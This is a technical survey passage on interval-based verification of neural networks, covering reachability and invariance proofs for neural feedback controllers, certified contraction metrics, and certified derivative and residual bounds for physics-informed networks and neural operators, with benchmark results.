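*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares two better methods. The interconnection-based method bounds the network separately on each face of the box. In the scalar loop, each face is a single point, so the bound on u at x = 1 is exactly −2 and the loss disappears. With more state variables, each face fixes only one of them, and the others still range over intervals. The interaction-based method also preserves cancellation between the plant and the controller on each face.

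They illustrate the difference with a two-state system:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The goal is to find boxes |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b that the state can never leave. On the face x₂ = b, the plant contributes x₁ to the rate of x₂, and the controller contributes −3x₁. Their sum is −2x₁, which is at most 2a, but bounding the two terms separately gives a looser bound of 4a. The interconnection-based method bounds them separately and proves that the state stays in the box for ratios a/b from 0.5 to 1.25. The interaction-based method combines them first and proves it for ratios from 0.5 to 2.5, which are all the ratios for which it is true. The simplest method can't prove it for any box, even though this plant is stable without a controller.

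### Bounds on the plant's Jacobian

The Jacobian that Jafarpour and colleagues bound is the plant's, not the network's. The plant has a known formula, so interval arithmetic can bound its derivatives with respect to the state, [J_x], and the input, [J_u]. The network enters through linear bounds from CROWN. In the simplest case, both bounds have the same slopes C:

C·x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C·x + d₂

For a reference state c and a reference input v, the mean-value form of the plant is

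f(x, N(x)) ∈ f(c, v) + [J_x]·(x − c) + [J_u]·(N(x) − v)

Replacing N(x) by its linear bounds and collecting the terms in x gives the coefficient

[J_x] + [J_u]·C

In the scalar loop this is 1 + 1·(−2) = −1, so the controller's stabilising effect is preserved. An interval Jacobian of the network could replace C here, but CROWN's lines allow the method to use existing verifiers.

Looseness in the network's bounds now has a limited effect. If CROWN encloses the controller between −2x − 0.1 and −2x + 0.1, then x′ lies between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1. The computed box shrinks towards [−0.1, 0.1] instead of zero.

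Jafarpour and colleagues place the reference point at a corner of the box instead of its centre. The differences x − c and N(x) − v then never change sign, which makes it easy to use a different line for each bound. As with any mean-value form, whether the corner or the centre gives tighter bounds depends on the function. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1], the corner version gives [−0.12, 0.16] and the centred version gives [−0.08, 0.08].

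A "mixed" variant tightens the bounds by changing one variable at a time. While the first variable moves, the others stay at the corner, so the partial derivative with respect to the first variable has to be bounded only over a smaller set. For (x₁ + x₂)², this narrows the corner version's bound to ±0.08.

As in the method for neural ODEs, the bounds on each face then determine how fast the box's corners move.

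### Measured results

The first test uses a bicycle model with four state variables. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers it around a circular obstacle towards the origin. The initial box is 0.1 wide in each position coordinate, and the test covers 1.5 seconds. The interaction-based method was slower than the interconnection-based one and more accurate only over short periods. Over longer periods the box widened, which loosened the bounds on the plant's Jacobian. Intersecting the two methods' bounds was more accurate than using either alone, and the mixed variant improved the interaction-based method with little extra computation.

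The second test runs a double integrator, a plant whose input sets its acceleration, for five time steps. This plant is linear, so its Jacobian is exact. ReachMM, the program by Jafarpour and colleagues, used the interaction-based method and split the boxes adaptively. The table gives the running time and the area of the computed set for a fast and a slow setting of each program.

| Program | Fast setting | Slow setting |
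|---|---|---|
| ReachMM | 0.10 s, area 0.062 | 1.76 s, area 0.0099 |
| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 0.21 s, area 0.15 | 3.15 s, area 0.010 |
| ReachLP, guided splitting | 0.91 s, area 0.53 | 2.16 s, area 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s, area 0.54 | 3.68 s, area 0.012 |

ReachMM's advantage over ReachLP probably comes from how it splits the boxes. Jafarpour and colleagues note that for linear plants their bound is the same as one from the earlier paper on ReachLP.

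ReachMM was also tested on benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying control systems. It verified an adaptive cruise control in 0.40 seconds and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre in 0.24 seconds, compared with 1.39 and 43.7 seconds for the verifier POLAR. For both, ReachMM used the interconnection-based method without Jacobian bounds. For a mechanical oscillator called TORA, ReachMM needed the plant's Jacobian and took 5.59 seconds, compared with 0.14 for POLAR. ReachMM failed on the other benchmarks, which run for longer, because the over-approximation grew too large.

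The largest test uses a platoon of vehicles with four state variables each. A network controls the leader, and the others follow it using simple formulas. The table gives running times in seconds.

| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.35 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
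| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach solved an easier version without disturbances or limits on acceleration. The interaction-based sets were tighter than the interconnection-based ones. The test shows that the method can handle a large plant, but the network has only four inputs, regardless of the platoon's length.

*immrax* (2024) describes a newer toolbox that builds these inclusion functions automatically. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested immrax on 12 discrete-time problems from the 2025 competition. It handled seven, proving three properties and computing reachable sets for four problems whose property is false. CORA handled eight, and their own tool, CLIPPER, handled ten. On a 12-state aeroplane model, immrax took 61 seconds and CLIPPER took 15, but immrax's final set was the tightest. immrax failed on a unicycle and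 two navigation problems, where the reachable set rotates and boxes fit badly. CLIPPER also reports boxes, but compensates by splitting more and can carry linear bounds across several time steps.

### Sets that the state never leaves

A reachability proof that covers five seconds doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the same construction to prove forward invariance, meaning that a state that starts in a set stays there forever. A box has this property if, for every i, x_i′ is never negative on the lower face in direction i and never positive on the upper face. Evaluating the system for the corners once checks all the faces. In the scalar loop with CROWN's ±0.1, the upper end of [−r, r] moves at a rate of at most −r + 0.1, so every box with r ≥ 0.1 passes. Unlike a control barrier function, this test doesn't require training a second function.

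Once the verifier has found one invariant box, it can easily find others. If the corners start at those of an invariant box and follow their own system forward in time, the box shrinks and stays invariant. It converges to a final box that attracts every trajectory that starts in the first box. In the scalar loop, [−1, 1] shrinks towards [−0.1, 0.1]. Running the system backwards expands the box until the test fails.

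Ordinary boxes rarely work for mechanical systems, because a position changes at a rate equal to the velocity. On the face where the position is largest, some states have a positive velocity and leave the box immediately. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore change coordinates, using a linear approximation of the loop near its resting state. A box in the new coordinates is a slanted box, or parallelotope, in the original ones. They bound the plant's Jacobian in the original coordinates and transform the result, because the plant's formulas are more complicated in the new coordinates and give looser bounds.

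The test system has two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network steers the leader, and the follower tracks it. Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 took 40 seconds. The first parallelotope keeps the leader's position coordinates within 0.06 of the resting state, while the obstacles are centred at (±4, ±4). The proof therefore covers the vehicles' behaviour near the goal, and a separate reachability proof must show that they get there safely.

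### Contractivity and the network's own Jacobian

A system is contracting if all its trajectories approach one another at an exponential rate. The gap δ between two neighbouring trajectories changes at the rate J·δ, where J is the Jacobian of the whole loop. If the plant is x′ = f(x) + B·u with a fixed matrix B, then

J = Df + B·DN

where Df is the Jacobian of f and DN that of the network. Linear bounds on the network's output are not enough here, because two functions can lie between the same lines and have very different slopes.

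In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) bounds DN with the plain interval product. He takes the pre-activation bounds from IBP and, like Meyer, multiplies from the input side. The activation is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). Its slope increases from 0 to 1, so over any pre-activation range the slope lies between its values at the two ends. He multiplies B into the last weight matrix first, which avoids a separate interval product.

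Distances don't have to be Euclidean. A positive definite matrix M(x), called a metric, can measure the squared length of a gap as δᵀMδ. The system contracts at rate c if, at every state,

A(x) = M·J + Jᵀ·M + M′ + 2c·M

is negative semidefinite, meaning that vᵀ·A·v ≤ 0 for every vector v. M′ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. Davydov uses a second network for the metric. He reshapes its output into a matrix P and sets M = PᵀP + ε·I, where I is the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. M′ depends on the derivatives of P, so the verifier needs an interval Jacobian of this network as well.

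### Checking and splitting the cells

Davydov divides the state space into boxes, or cells, and combines all these intervals to bound every entry of A over each cell. He then builds a fixed matrix G. Each diagonal entry of G is the upper end of the corresponding interval, and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value in its interval. For any vector v and any state in the cell,

vᵀ·A(x)·v ≤ |v|ᵀ·G·|v|

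where |v| holds the absolute values of v. If the largest eigenvalue of G is at most 0, the condition holds throughout the cell. If not, the verifier halves the cell along every axis, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cells for n state variables, and tries again.

The running example shows how splitting helps. The plant is x′ = −0.06x + u and the controller is u = −(tanh(x) − tanh(x/2)), with x in [0, 1]. With M = 1 and c = 0, the condition is −0.06 − y′ ≤ 0 over the whole interval, where y′ is the derivative of tanh(x) − tanh(x/2). The true y′ is at least 0.027, so the condition holds. But the interval Jacobian on the full box gives a lower bound of only −0.080 for y′, so the upper bound on −0.06 − y′ is +0.020 and the check fails. After one split, the upper bound is −0.346 on [0, 0.5] and −0.010 on [0.5, 1], so both halves pass.

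Davydov also uses the check to train the networks. The training loss adds up the positive eigenvalues of G over all cells, so a loss of zero is a proof. Training starts with a small region and enlarges it each time the loss reaches zero. It begins with 16 × 16 cells and switches to a finer grid if the loss stays positive for 2,000 epochs.

He tested this on an inverted pendulum, using a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and a metric network with two of 32. After 20,000 epochs, the method had verified the condition for angles up to 160° on either side of upright and angular velocities up to 5.33 radians per second. Each epoch required bounds on both networks for at least 256 cells. Both networks were trained to keep these bounds tight, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work on a controller trained without it.

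The guarantee is also weaker than the size of the region suggests. Davydov sets c = 0 in the derivation, which on its own only guarantees that distances between trajectories don't grow. Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that a bound on the distance between two trajectories requires a path between them that stays in the verified region. The pendulum's box is not forward invariant, because the pendulum's angle increases whenever its angular velocity is positive. Some trajectories therefore leave the box, and the proof doesn't cover them after that.

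### What limits the region and the dimension

Looseness in the interval Jacobian determines how small the cells must be. For a smooth network, the excess in the bound on A is at most a constant K times the cell's width, so if the condition holds with a margin m, cells of width m/K are small enough. Sixteen cells per axis means 256 cells for the pendulum, which has two state variables, but about 10¹² for a system with ten. Halving K doubles the allowed width, which reduces the number of cells by a factor of 4 with two state variables and about 1,000 with ten. Deeper networks tend to have a larger K, because IBP and the interval product both give looser bounds as depth increases.

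Preciado's experiments show the same problem for verification on a grid of points. Extrapolating from two-state results, he estimates that the grid would need 250,000 points for two state variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. In one test, where the metric was a tanh network with only six neurons, 13 of 20 training runs produced a metric that passed on a grid of 64 million points, and only one of those also passed on a grid of 4 million. He notes that both loose bounds and real variation in the metric can require a finer grid. A constant metric was enough to satisfy the condition on this system. It is worth trying first because it makes M′ zero and removes one of the two interval Jacobians.

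Some of the looseness in Davydov's check remains however small the cells are, because G discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries. This is harmless for a single matrix with two rows, whose eigenvalues don't depend on that sign, but it can matter with three or more rows. For example, if every entry of A is −1, A is negative semidefinite, but the largest eigenvalue of G is n − 2.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, changed three parts of the method:

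- **Network bounds.** They use linear bound propagation instead of IBP and plain interval products.
- **Order of operations.** They factor the condition so that terms can cancel before the last multiplication. In a one-state example, this tightens the bound from [−5.75, 1.5] to [−5, 0], which is enough to prove the condition.
- **Eigenvalue check.** They replace G with 2ⁿ matrices, one for each pattern of signs in v. The largest eigenvalue among these is exact for the given interval matrix.

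With these changes, they trained and verified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds. The region covers ±10 in each position coordinate, ±5 in each velocity and ±22.5° in roll and pitch, and the contraction rate is 0.1. They split only the roll and pitch ranges, which gave 100 cells, whereas ten cells along every axis would have given ten billion. Splitting these two angles was probably enough because, apart from thrust, they are the only state variables that enter the plant's equations nonlinearly. The experiment doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed. The eigenvalue check will also eventually limit the number of state variables, since it needs 1,024 matrices per cell for ten and about a billion for thirty.

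For discrete-time systems, *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) avoids Jacobians by comparing the distance between neighbouring states x and x + δ before and after one step. It uses α,β-CROWN to check that this distance shrinks. Because x and δ each have n components, the verifier must search over 2n variables instead of n.

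## Networks that solve differential equations

In a neural ODE, the network gives the rate at which a state changes. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead represents the solution itself. It takes a position x and a time t and returns an approximation v(x, t) to the solution of a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates a function's derivatives in space and time. An example is the heat equation, u_t = κ·u_xx, where subscripts denote derivatives and κ sets how fast heat spreads. The network's residual,

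R = v_t − κ·v_xx

would be zero everywhere if v solved the equation exactly. Training reduces the residual at a finite set of points.

Small residuals at those points do not guarantee a small residual between them. For example, sin(10πx) is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but reaches ±1 halfway between. A bound on the residual's slope limits how much it can change between points. If the residual is at most 0.01 at points 0.1 apart and its slope never exceeds 2, it is at most 0.01 + 2·0.05 = 0.11 everywhere. Since R contains a second derivative, its slope contains a third. A verifier therefore needs guaranteed bounds on higher derivatives, either to bound that slope or to enclose v_t and v_xx directly on small boxes that cover the domain.

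### Certified norms

*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* encloses the derivatives on boxes. Its method, AdaQuad, bounds integrals such as

∫ (v² + v_x² + v_xx²) dx

The square root of this integral is a Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function together with its derivatives. Error estimates for PDEs often use such norms.

AdaQuad divides the domain into boxes, or cells, and runs IBP on each one to bound the pre-activations. It then works back from the output, as RecurJac does but with plain interval products, to enclose Y(l), the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs of each layer l. The method keeps all of these matrices because it needs them for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let H(l) be the Hessian of one output with respect to the inputs of layer l. The last layer is linear, so H(L) = 0, and the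 chain rule gives

H(l−1) = W(l−1)ᵀ·[D(l−1)·H(l)·D(l−1) + diag(σ″·Y(l))]·W(l−1)

The first term in the brackets propagates the curvature of the later layers backward, and the second adds the curvature of the activation. Here σ″ is the rate at which the activation's slope changes, and Y(l) is the row for the chosen output. Replacing σ′ and σ″ with intervals gives bounds on every second derivative over the cell.

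AdaQuad squares these enclosures, adds them up and multiplies the result by the cell's volume. In the running example, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 1], the derivative lies in [−0.080, 0.607], so its square and the integral of that square both lie in [0, 0.368]. Splitting the interval in half narrows the bounds on the integral to [0.041, 0.218], and the true value is 0.113.

### Refining the cells

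The error bound for a cell is the width of its interval for the integral. AdaQuad chooses which cells to refine with Dörfler marking, a rule from finite-element methods that takes the cells with the largest errors until they account for a fraction θ of the total. In the running example, the left half contributes 0.099 of the 0.177 total error, so with θ = 0.5 AdaQuad would split only the left half.

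Suppose refinement always reduces the combined error of the marked cells to at most a fraction ρ of what it was. Each round then multiplies the total error by at most

1 − θ(1 − ρ)

With θ = ρ = 0.5, the error falls by at least a quarter per round, so 17 rounds reduce it by a factor of 100. The number of cells can grow much faster than the number of rounds. Interval errors shrink roughly in proportion to the cell width, so halving the error across an n-dimensional domain takes about 2ⁿ times as many cells.

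To guarantee a given ρ, the method needs the rate at which its intervals narrow as the cells shrink. For norms without derivatives, the paper takes this rate from the interval Jacobian. But the Jacobian bounds how much the network's true output can vary, and the IBP interval can be wider. In the running example, the derivative is at most 0.607 in absolute value on [0, 1], so the output varies by at most 0.607, but the IBP interval has width 1.224. The bounds are still sound, but the promised reduction isn't guaranteed. Using the mean-value form for the output would fix this, because its width is at most the derivative bound times the width of the cell.

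In a ReLU network, the inputs that activate a particular set of neurons form a convex region, so if the same neurons are active at every corner of a cell, the network is affine throughout the cell. AdaQuad can then integrate the output or its square exactly, and the cell no longer contributes to the error.

The experiments compare deep networks (three hidden layers of 32 neurons) with wide ones (one hidden layer of 200). The experiments on Sobolev norms halve each marked cell along every axis, which avoids estimating a rate but has no guaranteed ρ. On 100 tanh networks of each shape, trained to fit a narrow peak, the gap between the upper and lower bounds still shrank geometrically after a steeper initial drop. The initial gap was about ten times as large for the deep networks as for the wide ones. In another test, AdaQuad bounded the residual of a PINN on the unit square, and the gap again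 shrank geometrically. None of the tests has more than two inputs, and the paper gives no running times, so the amount of computation needed in higher dimensions is unknown.

### A centre value and a deviation

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, which they revised in 2026, work from the input to the output and store two numbers for each derivative: its exact value p at the centre of the cell and a bound P on how far it can move from that value within the cell. In the first layer, the derivative of a pre-activation is just a weight, so P = 0. For each later layer, the algorithm takes four steps:

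1. The sum |p| + P bounds the derivative on the whole cell. Multiplying by the half-width of each input and adding over the inputs gives ρ, the farthest the pre-activation can move from its central value.
2. A Taylor expansion turns ρ into a bound Q on how much the activation's slope can change.
3. If s is the slope at the centre, the derivative after the activation is s·p there, and it changes by at most (|s| + Q)(|p| + P) − |s|·|p| on the cell.
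4. Multiplying these changes by the absolute weights gives P for the next layer. The central derivatives go through the signed weights, so their cancellation is exact.

Step 1 applies the mean-value form to every pre-activation, so its ranges tighten faster than AdaQuad's IBP ranges as the cells shrink. On large cells, the symmetric deviation can make the range wider. In the running example on [0, 1], even the smallest valid Q gives 0.316 ± 0.443, or [−0.127, 0.760], while the plain interval Jacobian gives [−0.080, 0.607].

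For higher derivatives, the chain rule produces a sum of products. The second derivative of σ(z) with respect to inputs i and j is

σ″(z)·z_i·z_j + σ′(z)·z_ij

The rule in step 3 extends to products of any number of factors, so the algorithm can bound each term from the deviations it has already found. Haugen and colleagues need derivatives up to the fourth order because they approximate R on each cell by a linear function and integrate its square, and the error of this approximation depends on the second derivatives of R. A constant approximation would need only third derivatives, but its error bound would shrink linearly with the cell width instead of quadratically.

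In the revised version, Haugen and colleagues suggest that their method could also help with computer-assisted proofs, for example by simplifying the certification step in a 2026 study of the Euler equations for fluids. That study approximated a trained PINN by splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) to obtain interval bounds on its derivatives.

### Growth with order and depth

Higher derivatives require smaller cells. The number of terms in the chain rule grows from 1 for a first derivative to 15 for a fourth. The Taylor bound in step 2 also gets looser. It uses exact formulas for the derivatives of tanh up to order six and adds a remainder to cover higher orders. The table gives this remainder for a neuron whose pre-activation is zero at the centre of the cell and stays between −ρ and ρ throughout it.

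| Order of derivative | Terms in the chain rule | Remainder at ρ = 0.1 | Remainder at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0018 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 15 | 215 | 0.22 |

Much of this looseness is avoidable. The fourth derivative of tanh never exceeds 4.09 in absolute value, so it can't change by more than 8.18, yet the remainder at ρ = 0.1 is 215. Capping Q at the largest possible change would prevent such values with almost no extra computation.

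Each layer multiplies the bounds, and the factor is larger for higher-order derivatives. In AdaQuad's formula for H, the weights and slopes appear on both sides of the matrix, so a layer that can triple a first derivative can multiply a second derivative by 9 and, by the same reasoning, a fourth derivative by 81. Over three layers, these factors become 27, 729 and about 530,000. True derivatives can also grow this way, but the bounds can grow even when positive and negative terms in the network cancel.

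### Neural operators

A PINN solves one problem, so a new heat source requires a new network. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the heat source a(x), and returns the solution u(x) as another function. In a Fourier neural operator, a layer computes

z_new(x) = σ(W·z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − s)·z(s) ds)

The kernel κ is a sum of waves with trained coefficients, and the integral lets every position influence every other. Programs evaluate these functions on a grid, and a standard verifier uses only the grid values.

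*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* shows how grid-based verification can fail. Its example adds 0.1·(1 − cos(16πx)) to the input. This perturbation is zero at every multiple of 1/8, so a verifier that uses a grid of those eight points would certify that the output doesn't change. But the perturbation averages 0.1, so an operator that passes the input's average on to its output shifts the output by 0.1 everywhere.

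The paper therefore assumes bounds on the input function and its derivative at every position. It divides the domain into cells of width h. For each cell, it propagates two intervals through the layers, one bounding the value at the cell's left end (its node) and one bounding the derivative with respect to position over the whole cell.

| Operation | Value at a node | Derivative on a cell |
|---|---|---|
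| y = W·z + b | Interval arithmetic | W times the interval for z′ |
| y = σ(z), σ increasing | σ at both ends of the interval for z | Slope interval over the whole cell, times the interval for z′ |
| y(x) = b + ∫ κ(x − s)·z(s) ds | Upper bound: positive part of κ times the upper bound on z, plus negative part times the lower bound, integrated | The same with κ′ instead of κ |

In the last row, differentiating the integral changes only the kernel, so the result depends on the bounds on z. The method evaluates the integrand at two points inside each cell and uses the bounds on z′ to extend the node's interval for z to those points. The bounds on z′ also help bound the integration error, which is at most 0.128·h²·M per cell, where M bounds the integrand's slope.

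After the last layer, the derivative bound extends each node's interval across its cell. If M now bounds |y′| on the cell that starts at x_j, then

lower_j − M·(x − x_j) ≤ y(x) ≤ upper_j + M·(x − x_j)

### One cell with numbers

Suppose that, for the cell from 0.3 to 0.4, z lies in [0.20, 0.22] at the node and z′ lies in [0.5, 1] across the cell, and that the next step is y = tanh(z).

1. At the node, y lies in [tanh(0.20), tanh(0.22)] = [0.197, 0.217].
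2. Within the cell, z can move by at most 1·0.1 from its value at the node, so it lies in [0.10, 0.32].
3. Over this range, the slope of tanh lies in [0.904, 0.990]. Multiplying by [0.5, 1] gives y′ in [0.452, 0.990].
4. If this is the last layer, y lies in [0.197 − 0.099, 0.217 + 0.099] = [0.098, 0.316] throughout the cell.

If another integral follows and its kernel is constant at 0.5 over this cell, the cell contributes between 0.0068 and 0.0139 to that integral. Extending the node's interval to the two evaluation points widens this range by 0.0025 at each end, and the integration error widens it by only 0.0006 at each end.

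The rule for extending the bounds uses only the size of the derivative, not its sign. But y′ is positive here, so y can't fall below its value at the node. Using this would raise the lower end from 0.098 to 0.197 with almost no extra computation, because the method already stores the signed interval.

### Results for perturbed inputs

The first experiments vary the input by up to 0.001 at every position. The test problems are the Poisson equation in one and two dimensions, the Helmholtz equation for waves, and Burgers' equation for viscous flow. The ratio below is the certified width of the output divided by the largest width found by sampling. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the ratio may overstate how loose the bounds are.

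| Problem | Method | Certified ÷ sampled width | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | IBP | 56 | 0.55 s |
| Poisson, 1D | CROWN | 4.9 | 1,834 s |
| Helmholtz | IBP | 1.6 | 0.08 s |
| Helmholtz | CROWN | 1.4 | 243 s |
| Poisson, 2D | Linearised IBP | 7.5 | 9.8 s |
| Burgers | Linearised IBP | 4.9 | 121 s |

CROWN needs a backward pass for every output cell, which is too slow in two dimensions. The linearised method fixes one slope per cell for each activation, so the response to a perturbation becomes a linear operator plus a small remainder. It combines the layers before taking absolute values, which preserves cancellation between layers. It also bounds each cell by a surface through four corner values rather than by a constant.

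These two changes account for the good results in two dimensions. With neither change, the ratio for the 2D Poisson problem is 2,069. The corner surfaces alone reduce it to 651 and linearisation alone to 1,416, but together they reduce it to 7.5. Grid-based CROWN has a ratio of 451 on the same problem, but it uses neither change, so this comparison doesn't show that working with whole functions tightens the bounds.

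The looseness still grows exponentially with depth when the input can vary, and the paper doesn't attempt this kind of proof for its deepest network, an eight-layer weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one fixed input, the method proved that the model's temperature forecast for 15 July 2023 was at most 47.240°C anywhere in a region covering California. The certified interval was 0.04°C wide, and the calculation took 3.64 hours. A fixed input adds no uncertainty, so smaller cells and more accurate integration can keep narrowing the interval. But the weather data exist only on a grid, so the proof applies to one smooth function fitted to them. The bounds also leave out floating-point rounding error.

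### From the residual to the solution

For a fixed input, the same approach bounds the PDE residual. It differentiates the kernel twice and bounds the activation's second derivative, σ″(z)·(z′)² + σ′(z)·z″. Each differentiation multiplies a wave in the kernel by its frequency. For the one-dimensional networks, which use 32 modes, the factor reaches about 195 for a first derivative and 38,000 for a second. The certified intervals were still narrow with up to 268 million cells.

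A small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate solution, but a stability estimate from PDE theory limits how large the error can be for a given residual. For the heat equation with κ = 1 on a rod of length 1, the estimate by Haugen and colleagues bounds the error by 3 times the norm of the initial mismatch plus 1.27 times the norm of the residual. The bound assumes that v is exactly zero at both ends of the rod, which they ensure by multiplying the network's output by x(1 − x).

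For the neural operators, the stability estimates are far looser than the interval bounds. The table gives the largest values over the domain, except for the Burgers equation, where it gives ℓ2-type norms (square roots of integrated squares).

| Problem | Upper bound on residual | Width of residual interval | Upper bound on solution error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | 0.111 | 0.00001 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
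| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 0.0006 | 18 | 0.0007 |
| Poisson, 2D | 2.94 | 0.0011 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Burgers | 0.270 | 0.0035 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |

In the 1D Poisson problem, the estimate divides the residual by 8 and adds the error at the boundary, which gives a bound about five times the measured error. The Helmholtz problem is deliberately close to resonance. A wave at the resonant frequency produces a residual only 0.02 times its own size, so the error can be 50 times as large as the residual. In the norm used in the table, the factor is 64. For the Burgers problem, the estimate allows an initial error to grow by a factor of about 100 over the time interval. Tighter derivative bounds would barely change any of these results, because the residual intervals are already narrow.

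The last test applies a network repeatedly to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system with a fourth derivative. The certified residual stays below 10 for eight steps, then jumps to about 100,000 by steps 9 to 11. The gap between the upper and lower bounds stays below 15% throughout, so the jump reflects a real failure of the network rather than loose bounds. Even for the first eight steps, the stability estimate multiplies an initial error by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it gives no useful bound on the solution error.
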